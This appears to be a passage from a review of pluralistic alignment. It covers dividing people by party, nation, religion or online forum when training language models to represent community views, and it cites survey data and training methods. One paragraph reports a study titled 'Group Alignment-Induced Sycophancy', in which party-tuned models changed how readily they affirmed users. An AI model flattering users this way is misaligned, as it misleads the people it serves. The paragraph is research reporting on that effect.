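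In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) used a much larger corpus, 447,778 speeches from the UK Parliament, to fine-tune five models to write speeches for a given party and topic. To keep training stable, they dropped every affiliation with fewer than 1,000 speeches, which reduced 28 affiliations to 11. Conservatives and Labour supplied 83% of the remaining speeches, and their results were steady across models, while results for smaller groups varied more. A small group could still get good results if its members sounded alike. One model scored 0.664 out of 1 for the bishops in the House of Lords, while another scored only 0.436 for members with no affiliation. These scores measure how closely a speech resembles the party's average speech, so a model can score well by using the party's vocabulary even if it gets the party's policy wrong.

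A party's name alone can also leave out information that affects how people vote. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), simulated South Korean voters chose between candidates identified only by party. For the 2024 general election, one model predicted the wrong largest party with these labels but the correct one when the candidates were named.

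### Whose views a party model learns

Speeches reflect a politician's job as well as their beliefs. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) trained a classifier to identify a speaker's party from speeches given between 1996 and 2018, then studied its mistakes. Parties that governed together came to speak more alike. Members who switched parties usually changed how they spoke only after the switch, though any change of mind presumably came earlier. A model trained on such speeches therefore partly learns how to defend or attack a government.

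Politicians can also hold different opinions from the people who vote for them. Before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the BBC counted 218 Labour MPs for Remain and 10 for Leave. Lord Ashcroft's poll on the day of the vote found that 37% of people who had voted Labour in 2015 chose Leave. Among Conservatives, 57% of the MPs with a declared position backed Remain, but 58% of the party's voters chose Leave. A model trained on MPs' speeches from that spring would probably have missed the views of over a third of Labour voters, and could have wrongly shown most Conservative voters backing Remain.

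In *Issue Conflict and Consensus Among Party Leaders and Followers*, Herbert McClosky and colleagues (1960) compared American convention delegates with ordinary party supporters. The two parties' delegates disagreed sharply, while their supporters differed only moderately. Republican supporters' views were closer to those of Democratic leaders than to those of their own. American voters' parties now match their views much more closely, so the gap between delegates and supporters may be smaller today.

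Social media posts come from ordinary people, but not from a representative sample of them. *CommunityLM* assigned only 24% of the active users to a party. It excluded everyone who followed politicians from both parties, and those users are probably the most open to both.

Survey answers are the most direct source of voters' views. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, trained Democratic and Republican models on answers to Pew Research Center surveys. A large model rewrote each survey question as a chat message and wrote replies arguing for each option. Each party's model then learned to prefer the reply that matched its party's most common answer, so the opinions came from voters but the wording and arguments came from the large model.

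Both parties' models improved on questions held back from training, but the Democratic ones gained about six percentage points more from the same number of examples. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the original models already leaned left. The training also affected responses to an unrelated set of Reddit posts about personal conflicts, where the Republican models affirmed the poster less than the original models did and the Democratic models mostly did so more.

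| Work | Whose words or answers | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Journalists and Reddit users | People who read but don't post |
| Jiang and colleagues | Twitter users who follow one party's politicians | People who follow both parties, or few politicians |
| Stammbach and colleagues | Candidates for parliament | Their voters |
| Chalkidis and Brandl | Members of the European Parliament | Their voters |
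| Koniaris and colleagues | Members of both UK houses | Voters and the smallest parties |
| Zhao and colleagues | Survey respondents, in another model's words | Dissenters, and independents who lean neither way |

Candidates are the right source for a voter who wants to know what a party promises, but it is a mistake to present their answers as the views of everyone who votes for the party.

### Who belongs to a party

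People also misjudge who supports a party. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked Americans to estimate what share of each party belonged to groups that people associate with it.

| Group | Average estimate | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender | 32% | 6% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38% | 2% |

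Supporters of both parties made these errors, and made larger ones about the other party. People came to see the other party's supporters as less extreme after Ahler and Sood told them the real figures.

A model prompted to speak for a party could easily repeat such errors, since it relies on text by people who hold these beliefs. A "Republican" comment on income tax written from the position of a very high earner would describe the circumstances of about one Republican in fifty. Prompted models also tend to overstate how much party determines opinion, by a factor of 2.5 to 7.6 in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026).

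### Factions inside the parties

The Pew Research Center's 2021 political typology, *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, groups Americans by their opinions instead of their party. Pew surveyed more than 10,000 adults and used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers.

| Group | Share of adults | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Faith and Flag Conservatives | 10% | Conservative on almost everything; want policy to support religious values |
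| Committed Conservatives | 7% | Conservative, but softer on immigration |
| Populist Right | 11% | Critical of immigration and of large corporations |
| Ambivalent Right | 12% | Favour small government, but most support legal abortion |
| Stressed Sideliners | 15% | Mixed views and little interest in politics |
| Outsider Left | 10% | Young, liberal and frustrated with the Democratic Party |
| Democratic Mainstays | 16% | Loyal Democrats, moderate on some issues |
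| Establishment Liberals | 13% | Liberal, and open to compromise |
| Progressive Left | 6% | Want far-reaching change |

The first four groups lean Republican and together make up 40% of adults. The Ambivalent Right are 30% of that coalition, and a single Republican model that gives the party's majority answer on abortion would omit the view most of them hold. On corporate power, the same model could represent either the Populist Right or more business-friendly Republicans, but not both.

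A pool could have one model for each of the nine groups, but the text would be hard to find because people don't register or post in forums under names like Ambivalent Right. A builder would have to identify members by their survey answers, and could then train on those answers as Zhao and colleagues did. The groups also depend on which questions the survey asks and how many clusters the analysts choose, and Pew's 2017 edition produced a different set.

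Dividing by ideology instead of party is simpler, with models for the left, centre and right. It works across countries with different parties and doesn't treat a party as a unified bloc. But, as Broockman pointed out, a single scale can label people moderate when they hold a mix of left-wing and right-wing views.

### The case for stopping at party

Party separates opinions on a wide range of questions. In the Pew data that Zhao and colleagues used for training, Democrats and Republicans had different most common answers on 939 of 1,065 questions, compared with 450 for men and women. This count somewhat overstates the divide, since the top answers can differ even when the parties are only a few points apart. With its political pool, *Modular Pluralism* also improved most at steering when the requested attribute was a party.

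Language models also distinguish the parties easily. Tam found a single direction in the internal activity of an eight-billion-parameter model that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Given one random tweet from each party, this direction ranks them correctly 94.5% of the time. A builder can therefore expect a party label to clearly affect the output.

Voters also take cues from their parties, which makes politicians' statements a better guide to public opinion than the gap between politicians and voters might suggest. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed American students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal and told them which party backed it. Liberal students tended to support whatever Democrats backed, and conservative students whatever Republicans backed, largely regardless of whether the proposal was generous or strict.

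Dividing by party also makes models more accountable, because a party has officials and a published programme and can point out when a model misstates its position. No one has the authority to do that for suburban women or people under 30. In some applications, users need to know about parties specifically. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) considers Overton pluralism the best fit for voting advice, where an answer could also show how far the parties agree. Splitting the parties into factions for this purpose would describe options that are not on the ballot.

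These are good reasons to divide by party for electoral questions and for national issues on which the parties have taken clear sides. They are much weaker for questions that parties rarely discuss.

### What a two-party pool leaves out

Party sometimes predicts little about people's views, even on public issues. In the 2020 survey that Jiang and colleagues used, Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings of Asian people differed by 5.5 points out of 100, and their ratings of white people by 5.9. Their ratings of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on COVID-19, differed by only 8.4 points in April 2020, before he became a much more partisan figure. Because these gaps can change, a builder can't decide once and for all which subjects are partisan.

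Party may explain little of a disagreement even when the parties' voters visibly differ. In the Brexit vote, Conservative and Labour voters differed by 21 points, but party would account for only about 4% of the variance in their votes if the two groups were equal in number. Separate Leave and Remain models would have represented this disagreement far better than Conservative and Labour ones.

Independents are the most obvious group that a division by party leaves out. Zhao and colleagues counted independents who leaned towards a party as its supporters and dropped the rest. Counting leaners as supporters is reasonable because they mostly vote like partisans, but dropping the others leaves them with no model. A "centre" model would not necessarily represent them, since people with little interest in politics may have no settled position halfway between the parties.

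A two-party pool also handles cross-pressured voters badly, meaning people who agree with one party on some issues and with the other on the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters divide as follows:

| | Want higher taxes | Do not want higher taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Want legal abortion | 35% | 20% |
| Do not want legal abortion | 15% | 30% |

If the Democratic model's answers favor both policies and the Republican model's answers oppose both, the pool covers each side of each question, but neither model's answers match the combination of views that 35% of voters hold. Someone whose religious convictions lead them to oppose abortion and want higher taxes to help the poor would find one of these conclusions in each model's answers, and might not find the religious argument for higher taxes in either.

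## Dividing by nation and world region

Party models are of little use outside their own country, so builders of systems with users around the world often divide people by nation instead. Nations are convenient because censuses supply the population weights and there are representative national opinion surveys, which few subcultures have. Most countries also have only a few official languages, and their schools, courts and broadcasters mostly operate within their borders. National law also shapes what people argue about. In the Netherlands, where assisted dying is legal, people argue largely about its limits, while in a country that bans it, they argue about whether to allow it at all.

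### What the surveys cover

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about family, religion, politics and morals, such as how justifiable euthanasia is on a scale from 1 to 10. The 2017–2022 wave surveyed over 80,000 people in 66 countries. The Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study, has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical national sample at 1,200 people or more.

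*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses national surveys to test language models. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, it gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. It has no information about individual respondents, so a builder can't use it to see how answers vary by region or religion within a country.

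The dataset also has many gaps. The version that Wu and colleagues used covers 2,088 questions and 131 countries, but it has answers for only 28,763 of the roughly 273,500 possible pairs of a question and a country, or about one in ten. The average question has answers from only 14 countries, so a builder with 131 national models could not compare all of them on the same question. The missing countries are unlikely to be random, since pollsters find it hardest to work in places that are very poor, at war or under a government that restricts surveys.

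### How much variation lies between countries

Most disagreement about values is among people who live in the same country. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores people on four scales, such as individualism and how readily they accept inequalities of power. About 80% of the variation in scores was within countries and 20% between them.

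Other estimates of the between-country share are lower. Hofstede's own figure for the survey answers behind the framework was 4.2%, and Gerhart and Fang reanalyzed the same data and put it at 1–7%. For two groups of equal size, a 4% share corresponds to 60% and 40% support, as in the earlier example, and a 20% share corresponds to about 72% and 28%.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets that measured values differently: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Almost everywhere, people rated autonomy, relationships and competence as important. Only values related to conformity seemed likely to be part of a culture shared by members of a country.

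*On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest case for dividing by nation. It argues that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to measure. When the researchers averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, nations accounted for most of the variation between those averages. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups added almost nothing to what nations explained.

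### Why the estimates differ

These findings are compatible because averaging removes most of the disagreement among individuals. Suppose 5% of the variance in people's answers lies between nations, 2% between towns in the same nation, and 93% between people in the same town. If a researcher averages the answers of 100 people in each town, individual differences mostly cancel out, and their contribution to the variance falls from 93 to 0.93. The variance of the town averages is then 5 + 2 + 0.93 = 7.93, so the national share rises from 5% to 5 / 7.93, or 63%, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Robinson's correlations were stronger between larger areas for a similar reason.

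The figure from Taras and colleagues also involves some averaging, because their data points are sample means. The between-country share for individuals is therefore probably below 20%.

Akaliyski and colleagues treat individual variation largely as noise around a nation's central tendency, which is reasonable for comparing societies. But averaging removes most of the range of views that an Overton answer needs.

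The share also depends on the question. In the data that Durmus and colleagues used, 83% of Russians and 41% of Americans said a strong economy was more important than a good democracy. With two groups of equal size, nationality would explain about 19% of the variance in those answers. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, so nationality explains none of the variance in those answers. The choice of countries matters too, since a sample of European countries will usually show smaller differences than a worldwide one.

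Many small differences together can still identify a country. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess a respondent's country from their survey answers. It was right 89.4% of the time for five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), compared with 20% for random guessing.

For example, two countries might split 60–40 in opposite directions on each of 25 independent questions. Nationality would explain only 4% of the variance on any one question, but guessing a person's country from the side they take on most of the 25 would be right about 85% of the time. A national model can therefore be recognisably national over a long conversation and still be a poor guide to what one citizen thinks about a single question, such as assisted dying.

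### Training a model on national answers

A builder can train a model directly on each country's distribution of survey answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the World Values Survey. Each training prompt names a country and gives a question with lettered options. The target is the real split of answers in that country. When the question was how interested someone from Andorra would be in politics, the target was 15% very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all.

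The model's prediction is the probability it gives to each letter as the first token of its answer. Training adjusts a LoRA add-on to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and predicted distributions:

$$L = \sum_i P_{\text{human}}(o_i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(o_i)}{P_{\text{model}}(o_i)}$$

Here $o_i$ is an answer option. The loss is zero when the distributions match, and it becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an option that many people chose. This penalises the tendency of prompted models to put nearly all their probability on one answer.

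Cao and colleagues trained on 150 questions and 46 countries. They held out about 60 questions, mainly on politics, along with eight African countries and eleven medium-GDP countries (Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups). As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. The table gives the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon measure, so 1 is a perfect match.

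| Test | Prompted only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions, new African countries | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Old questions, new medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| New questions, old countries | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| New questions, new African countries | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| New questions, new medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |
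| Average | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

Fine-tuning raised the average by 0.210, and 0.173 of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country. So more than four fifths of the improvement came from learning how answers are distributed among people in general. This fits the evidence that most variation is within countries, which would make national distributions fairly similar.

New questions were harder than new countries, and on new questions the right country name added only 0.02 to 0.03. This is discouraging because builders mainly need predictions for questions that no survey has asked. The fine-tuned models' answers also varied less between countries than real answers do.

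The method works better on some models than others. Wu and colleagues applied it to four more models, using 35% of GlobalOpinionQA's questions for training, and the Jensen-Shannon distance ranged from 0.217 to 0.539. It did best on Mistral-7B, where it clearly beat their own method of generating several perspectives per demographic group. On Qwen2.5-7B it did worse than the 0.394 scored by a prompt that only named the country. Wu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and more tuning for each model might have helped.

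Models trained this way predict percentages and can't write a comment for an Overton answer. *PLURAL* uses survey data to train models that write text. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept only questions about what people ought to do, such as how to rank family against leisure. They left out questions about facts or habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone goes to a religious service. For each respondent, other language models then wrote realistic dilemmas, each with two replies, one matching the person's answers and one taking a contrasting view. This produced about 500,000 examples.

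For each of the five countries in their classifier test, the researchers trained a separate model to prefer the matching replies. They compared the models with GLOBE, an older study of middle managers in 62 societies that scores each society on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the average error by from 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%. However, the trained models retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles.

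The trained models barely changed on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training makes the models harder to train toward some national views, such as that men have more right to a job than women. Their dataset includes arguments for such views where respondents held them, and they leave builders to decide whether a national model should repeat them.

### National norms and personal choices

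People may also follow a norm they dislike, or break one they consider proper. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations where a custom conflicts with a preference. For example, a guest at an Indian dinner might want to start eating while the food is hot, even though the custom is to wait for the host. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate.

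Brazilians and Indians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought proper. Americans and South Africans were slightly more willing to follow the custom than they thought others would expect. The gaps were modest overall, but they mean a builder has to decide whether a "Brazilian" model represents what Brazilians would do or what they think is expected of them. *PLURAL* trains on individuals' answers, but its human evaluation measured something closer to a norm. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two replies was more typical of their country's values, and picked the trained model's about 66% of the time.

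Participants in *Whose Norms?* agreed with one another least about situations in their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with evidence that people see more variety in groups they belong to. If that explains the result, text that outsiders write about a country may make its customs look more settled than they are, and a model prompted to represent that country could reproduce that impression.

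The models in the study were poor at predicting which situations people disagreed about. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24. Providing a participant's country, age and gender helped some models and made others worse. But most situations concerned etiquette and everyday customs and allowed only two responses, so the results may not carry over to moral questions.

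A person's general values are also a weak guide to what they would do in a particular case. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, gave more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore both standard value questionnaires and realistic dilemmas. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in the dilemmas, and the order of those values could reverse from one topic to another. A national model trained on survey answers about the importance of family may therefore give poor advice about a particular family conflict.

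### Continents, nations and regions

Dividing by continent takes fewer models than dividing by nation, and *Modular Pluralism* tested a set of continent models. But a continent is a crude cultural unit. China and India have nearly 60% of Asia's population, so an "Asian" model weighted by population would mostly average those two countries and reflect little of Japan or Saudi Arabia. Taras and colleagues note that Hofstede's maps of countries with similar values often group countries from different continents.

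Smaller world regions may be more useful. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, a Springer Nature press release, describes a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev of over 400,000 World Values Survey respondents in 76 countries. Over about 40 years, values seem to have diverged globally, with rich Western countries growing more distinct, but countries within the same region seem to have become more alike. A regional model could stand in for a country without survey data, although it would hide the remaining differences between neighbours.

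Going the other way, to regions within a nation, matters greatly on some questions. The Pew Research Center interviewed almost 30,000 Indian adults in 17 languages for its 2021 report *Religion in India*. It asked how important being Hindu is to being truly Indian. Among Hindus, the share who said "very important" varied widely:

| Hindus in... | "Very important" |
|---|---|
| India as a whole | 64% |
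| Central India | 83% |
| Northern India | 69% |
| Southern India | 42% |

This divide is partly linguistic, since Hindi dominates in the north and centre while most southerners speak languages such as Tamil or Telugu. The gap between central and southern India is 41 points, about the same as between Russians and Americans on democracy and the economy. A single Indian model that gives the Hindu majority's answer would misrepresent most Hindus in the south. *PLURAL* matches its 100 Indian respondents to the population by sex, age and education but not by region, which does not prevent this error.

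However, dividing every nation into regions would not be worth the effort. Taras and colleagues, who criticize dividing by nation, point out that smaller areas may be more uniform internally but often resemble one another, so a builder could end up with many nearly identical models. Akaliyski and colleagues, who defend dividing by nation, likewise find that groups within a large country cluster around the national average.

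Taras and colleagues would rather divide people by profession, social class or the political freedom of their society. Profession and class cut across nations, but political freedom still groups whole nations. Akaliyski and colleagues found that social and demographic categories explained little of the variation between group averages beyond what nationality explained. Because this finding is about averages, it doesn't rule out profession or class as a useful way to divide individuals.

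A sensible compromise is to start with nations and split one only where surveys show that its regions differ widely on the questions the system must answer. Yao and colleagues recruited participants in a similar way, from different regions in China and different ethnic groups in Singapore. They found that leaving out some subgroups changed the estimate of a community's values.

### Language as a proxy for nation

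Durmus and colleagues translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish to test whether a model could infer a user's culture from the language of the question, which would be easier than using nationality. The model's answers did not move towards those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. When asked in Russian, it still answered more like people in the United States and some European countries.

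Prompting by language and prompting by nationality could produce opposite answers. One question asked whether a government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. When the prompt was in English and asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model answered yes, as 57% of Turkish respondents had. Asked the same question in Turkish, it answered no and defended free speech. The model dates from 2023 and was trained mostly on English text and American feedback, but Agarwal and colleagues cite more recent work with a similar result for models built for particular regions. They call these models "fluent but foreign" because they write the local language well but still reflect American values.

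Cao and colleagues found that the language of the prompt made little difference once a model had been trained on survey answers. Their fine-tuned Llama model averaged 0.816 with the Chinese version of the survey and 0.823 with the English one. Whether the training data contain people's opinions seems to matter more than the language.

Languages and nations also don't match one to one. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, while Switzerland has four national languages. A user who writes in French could be from Quebec, Senegal or Belgium. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country and language as interchangeable proxies for culture.

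### People whom a national pool misses

The World Values Survey samples a country's residents, so emigrants count towards the country they have moved to. In the 2023 runoff for Turkey's presidency, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won 52% of the vote overall but about 67% of the votes cast in Germany. A model of Turkey would therefore understate support for Erdoğan among Turkish voters in Germany. A model of Germany would hardly represent them, because the country's roughly three million people of Turkish origin would make up about 40 of a representative sample of 1,200.

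A better definition of membership only partly solves this. When recruiting participants, Yao and colleagues considered ethnicity, residence, main language, family background and the culture people said they belonged to, rather than relying on passports. They accepted people if the evidence was consistent overall. This would let in a long-settled immigrant without citizenship, but someone whose answers point to two countries, such as a person of Korean descent who grew up in Japan, might not qualify for either.

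Dividing by nation leaves stateless peoples without a model of their own. Perhaps 30 million Kurds live mostly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and they would be a minority in each country's model. A builder could try to combine Kurdish speakers' responses from the separate national surveys, but the latest wave of the World Values Survey did not include Syria, and the other countries' samples were not designed to represent Kurds.

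## Dividing by religion and by subculture

Religions and subcultures cross both national borders and party lines. American Catholics, for example, lean Republican by only 49% to 44%, so a pool divided by party splits their views between two models, and a pool divided by nation mixes them with everyone else's. Surveys measure religion fairly well, but believers rarely label their writing with it. Subcultures produce enormous amounts of text in online forums, but nobody surveys their members.

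### Four levels of religious grouping

A builder can divide believers by faith (such as Christianity or Islam), by tradition within a faith (such as Catholicism), by denomination (a single church organisation, such as the Southern Baptist Convention) or by observance (how much people practise). The US census does not collect data on religion, so the best American figures come from the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study. *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's 2023–24 edition, in which 36,908 adults answered questions that included whether abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

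| Group | Share of adults | Abortion should be legal |
|---|---|---|
| All Christians | 62% | 52% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 23% | 33% |
| Mainline Protestants | 11% | 69% |
| Historically Black Protestant churches | 5% | 72% |
| Catholics | 19% | 59% |
| Jews | 2% | 83% |
| Muslims | 1% | 57% |
| Buddhists | 1% | 79% |
| Hindus | 1% | 82% |
| No religion | 29% | 85% |

Christians and Muslims differ by only 5 points, but evangelicals and mainline Protestants differ by 36. Evangelicals stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, while mainline Protestants belong to older and generally more liberal churches. A single Christian model would predict an almost even split, which describes neither group. The table also shows why a religious pool needs a model for people without a religion, who outnumber evangelicals.

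The variance formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much each division explains. Dividing adults into Christians, members of other religions and people with no religion explains about 10% of the variance in their answers on abortion. Adding a separate model for evangelicals raises that to about 16%, and dividing the remaining Christians by tradition raises it only to about 17%.

But the right division depends on the question. Mainline Protestants and members of historically Black churches give nearly the same answer on abortion, yet 72% of mainline Protestants think society should accept homosexuality, compared with 61% of Black church members. They differ even more in politics, as 41% of mainline Protestants and 72% of Black church members lean Democratic. A builder who merged the two groups because they agree on abortion would get a model that represents them poorly on most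 other questions.

Denomination is an untidy level of division because people who share a name can fall into different traditions. Pew Research Center (2025) assigns Protestants to a tradition by their specific denomination, so Southern Baptists count as evangelical, members of the American Baptist Churches USA as mainline, and members of the National Baptist Convention as historically Black Protestant. The Black Baptist woman from Georgia in the earlier example could belong to any of the three, so knowing only that she is Baptist does little to identify which average applies to her. Samples of single denominations can also be small. According to Pew Research Center's *2023-24 U.S. Religious Landscape Study Interactive Database* (2025), the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America accounts for 1% of adults, or roughly 370 people in a sample of this size.

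Observance can divide a denomination almost as deeply as tradition divides Protestants. In 2014 data from Pew Research Center's *Views about abortion among members of the Southern Baptist Convention*, 24% of members who called religion very important supported legal abortion, compared with 55% of those who called it somewhat important. The average of the two, weighted by sample size, is about 29%, close to the 33% among all evangelicals that year. Knowing that an evangelical was Southern Baptist therefore helped little in predicting their view on abortion, but also knowing how important religion was to them helped a lot.

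The effect of observance varies between traditions. In *Flipping the Script*, Cromer, Raucher and Whitesell break down 2025 data from PRRI, an American institute that polls on religion. PRRI surveyed 22,111 people, according to the religious news agency RNS.

| Support for legal abortion | All members | Those who attend services weekly or monthly |
|---|---|---|
| White evangelical Protestants | 27% | 17% |
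| White Catholics | 57% | 34% |
| White mainline Protestants | 65% | 57% |
| Black Protestants | 70% | 62% |

Frequent churchgoers are less supportive of abortion in every group in the table, but the gap is 23 points among white Catholics and only 8 to 10 points in the other groups. Black Protestants who attend often are still more supportive than white Catholics as a whole. A prompt for "a devout Christian" therefore doesn't specify a position on abortion, although a model may well produce one.

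It is worth dividing Catholics by observance. WAMC's *6 in 10 U.S. Catholics are in favor of abortion rights* (2024) cites an earlier Pew survey in which 34% of weekly Mass-goers supported abortion rights, compared with 68% of those who attend monthly or less. About three in ten Catholics attend regularly, and at that ratio attendance explains roughly 10% of the variance in Catholics' answers, as much as the three-way division by faith explains among all adults. Attendance may not cause the difference, since people who disagree with their church may stop going. This doesn't affect the prediction, but it means the most active members are a poor sample of everyone who identifies as Catholic.

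All these figures describe the United States. A religious label can mean different things in different countries, or even in different parts of one country, as with Hindus in central and southern India.

### Doctrine and members' opinions

The easiest religious texts to collect are scripture, official statements and sermons. A community model trained on them learns what a religion teaches, which can be far from what its members think. The Catholic Church teaches that abortion is always immoral, but only 39% of American Catholics want it to be illegal in all or most cases (Catholic News Agency, *Pew data profiles demographics, beliefs, and practices of U.S. Catholics*).

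Southern Baptists show a similar gap even though most of them oppose abortion. Delegates to the denomination's 2021 annual meeting passed a resolution that rejected any exceptions to a ban, according to Baptist Standard's *Religious Americans hold complicated views on abortion*. A study reported by Baptist News Global found that 33% of Southern Baptists supported an outright ban that year, and 27% in each of the next two years. A model trained on the resolution would take a position that about two thirds of members did not share.

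Clergy are not always stricter than their congregations. Cromer and colleagues report that 73% of mainline Protestant clergy opposed the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right. Members were asked a different question, but the clergy seem at least as liberal, since 65% of white mainline Protestants support legal abortion. So a builder can't correct a model trained on sermons just by shifting its answers in a liberal direction.

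Some of the gap between doctrine and opinion arises because the surveys are about what the law should be, and a Catholic can consider abortion gravely wrong and still oppose a ban. A model that learned only the 59% figure might write as if most Catholics approved of abortion, though the survey did not measure approval.

Both kinds of model are useful, because some users want to know what Catholicism teaches about assisted dying, which is a question of doctrine, and others want to know what Catholics think, which surveys can answer. A builder could keep both models and name them separately, one for Catholic teaching and one for American Catholics. An Overton answer could draw on both. In a distributional answer, the model of church teaching should have no population weight, because it represents an institution's position and the church's members are already counted in the other model.

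### Tests of how models treat religion

Three studies from 2026 tested how models handle religion, which matters most for communities that rely on prompting. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared models' answers with public opinion in Asia. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% for how well it represented opinion on non-religious questions and about 90.2% on questions that mentioned religion. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by a similar amount, from 94.6% to about 89.9%. GPT-4o-mini also misrepresented India's religious groups on a test of stereotypes. Asking in the local language brought answers closer to people's real ones in all three models compared on this point, unlike in the older experiment by Durmus and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small and no longer new, so the size of the gap may have changed.

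Models can also leave religion out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested models on everyday ethical questions and found that their answers generally lacked religious ideas, practices or leaders. The researchers also asked 1,125 people how relevant religion was to each of 343 such questions, which provides a standard for judging when the omission matters. An ensemble could leave religion out even with a good Catholic model in the pool, because the main model might drop the religious reasoning when it summarises the comments. Models can also neglect religion when a prompt combines it with other attributes.

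The choice of underlying model matters too. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) asked 20 models for guidance about joining or leaving various religions. Nearly all supported joining the Catholic Church, and on average they were neutral about leaving it. Nearly all discouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged leaving. The models disagreed about Buddhism, which made their average treatment of it look balanced. Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two others strongly disfavoured it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it. Different models prompted to speak as a Buddhist may therefore give different comments, though the experiment tested advice to users, not role-play.

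### Learning what a forum prefers

Forums offer text that believers wrote themselves, but a forum's members may not be typical of their religion. Noble and Bernardy (2022), in *Conditional Language Models for Community-Level Linguistic Variation*, describe the subreddit r/Catholicism as a place for practising Catholics. A model trained on it would probably reflect a level of support for legal abortion closer to the 36% that Pew found among Catholics who attend Mass than to the 59% among all Catholics. The model might therefore represent the forum very well but misrepresent Catholics as a whole.

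*ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) treats each forum as a community. It uses questions and answers from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Reddit users vote comments up or down, and *ComPO* takes those votes as a record of what each community prefers. It pairs two comments on the same post and counts the later one as preferred if it has at least twice as many upvotes. The order matters because earlier comments have longer to collect votes. The resulting dataset has about 1.37 million training pairs, over half of them about gender and sexuality.

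The method places the subreddit's name in front of each question. A Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters first learns to write the preferred comment. A second stage, called direct preference optimisation, then trains it on both comments with this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid r, x)}{p_{\text{sft}}(y_w \mid r, x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid r, x)}{p_{\text{sft}}(y_l \mid r, x)}\right)$$

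Here $r$ is the subreddit's name, $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the preferred comment and $y_l$ is the other one. The model in training is $p_\theta$, and $p_{\text{sft}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. The constant $\beta$ scales the comparison, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the ratio of the comment's probability under $p_\theta$ to its probability under $p_{\text{sft}}$ grows for the preferred comment relative to the other one. Because $r$ is part of the input, the model can rank the same pair of comments in opposite orders for r/Conservative and r/askliberal.

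The researchers tested the result by having GPT-4 judge which of two answers would get more upvotes in the subreddit. They compared their model with one trained the same way but without subreddit names. As a control, they also gave their model the name of a random subreddit from the same domain.

| Domain | Subreddits | Right name beats no name | Right name beats random name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 63 | 59.7% | 58.8% |
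| History | 5 | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Science | 71 | 55.6% | 55.8% |
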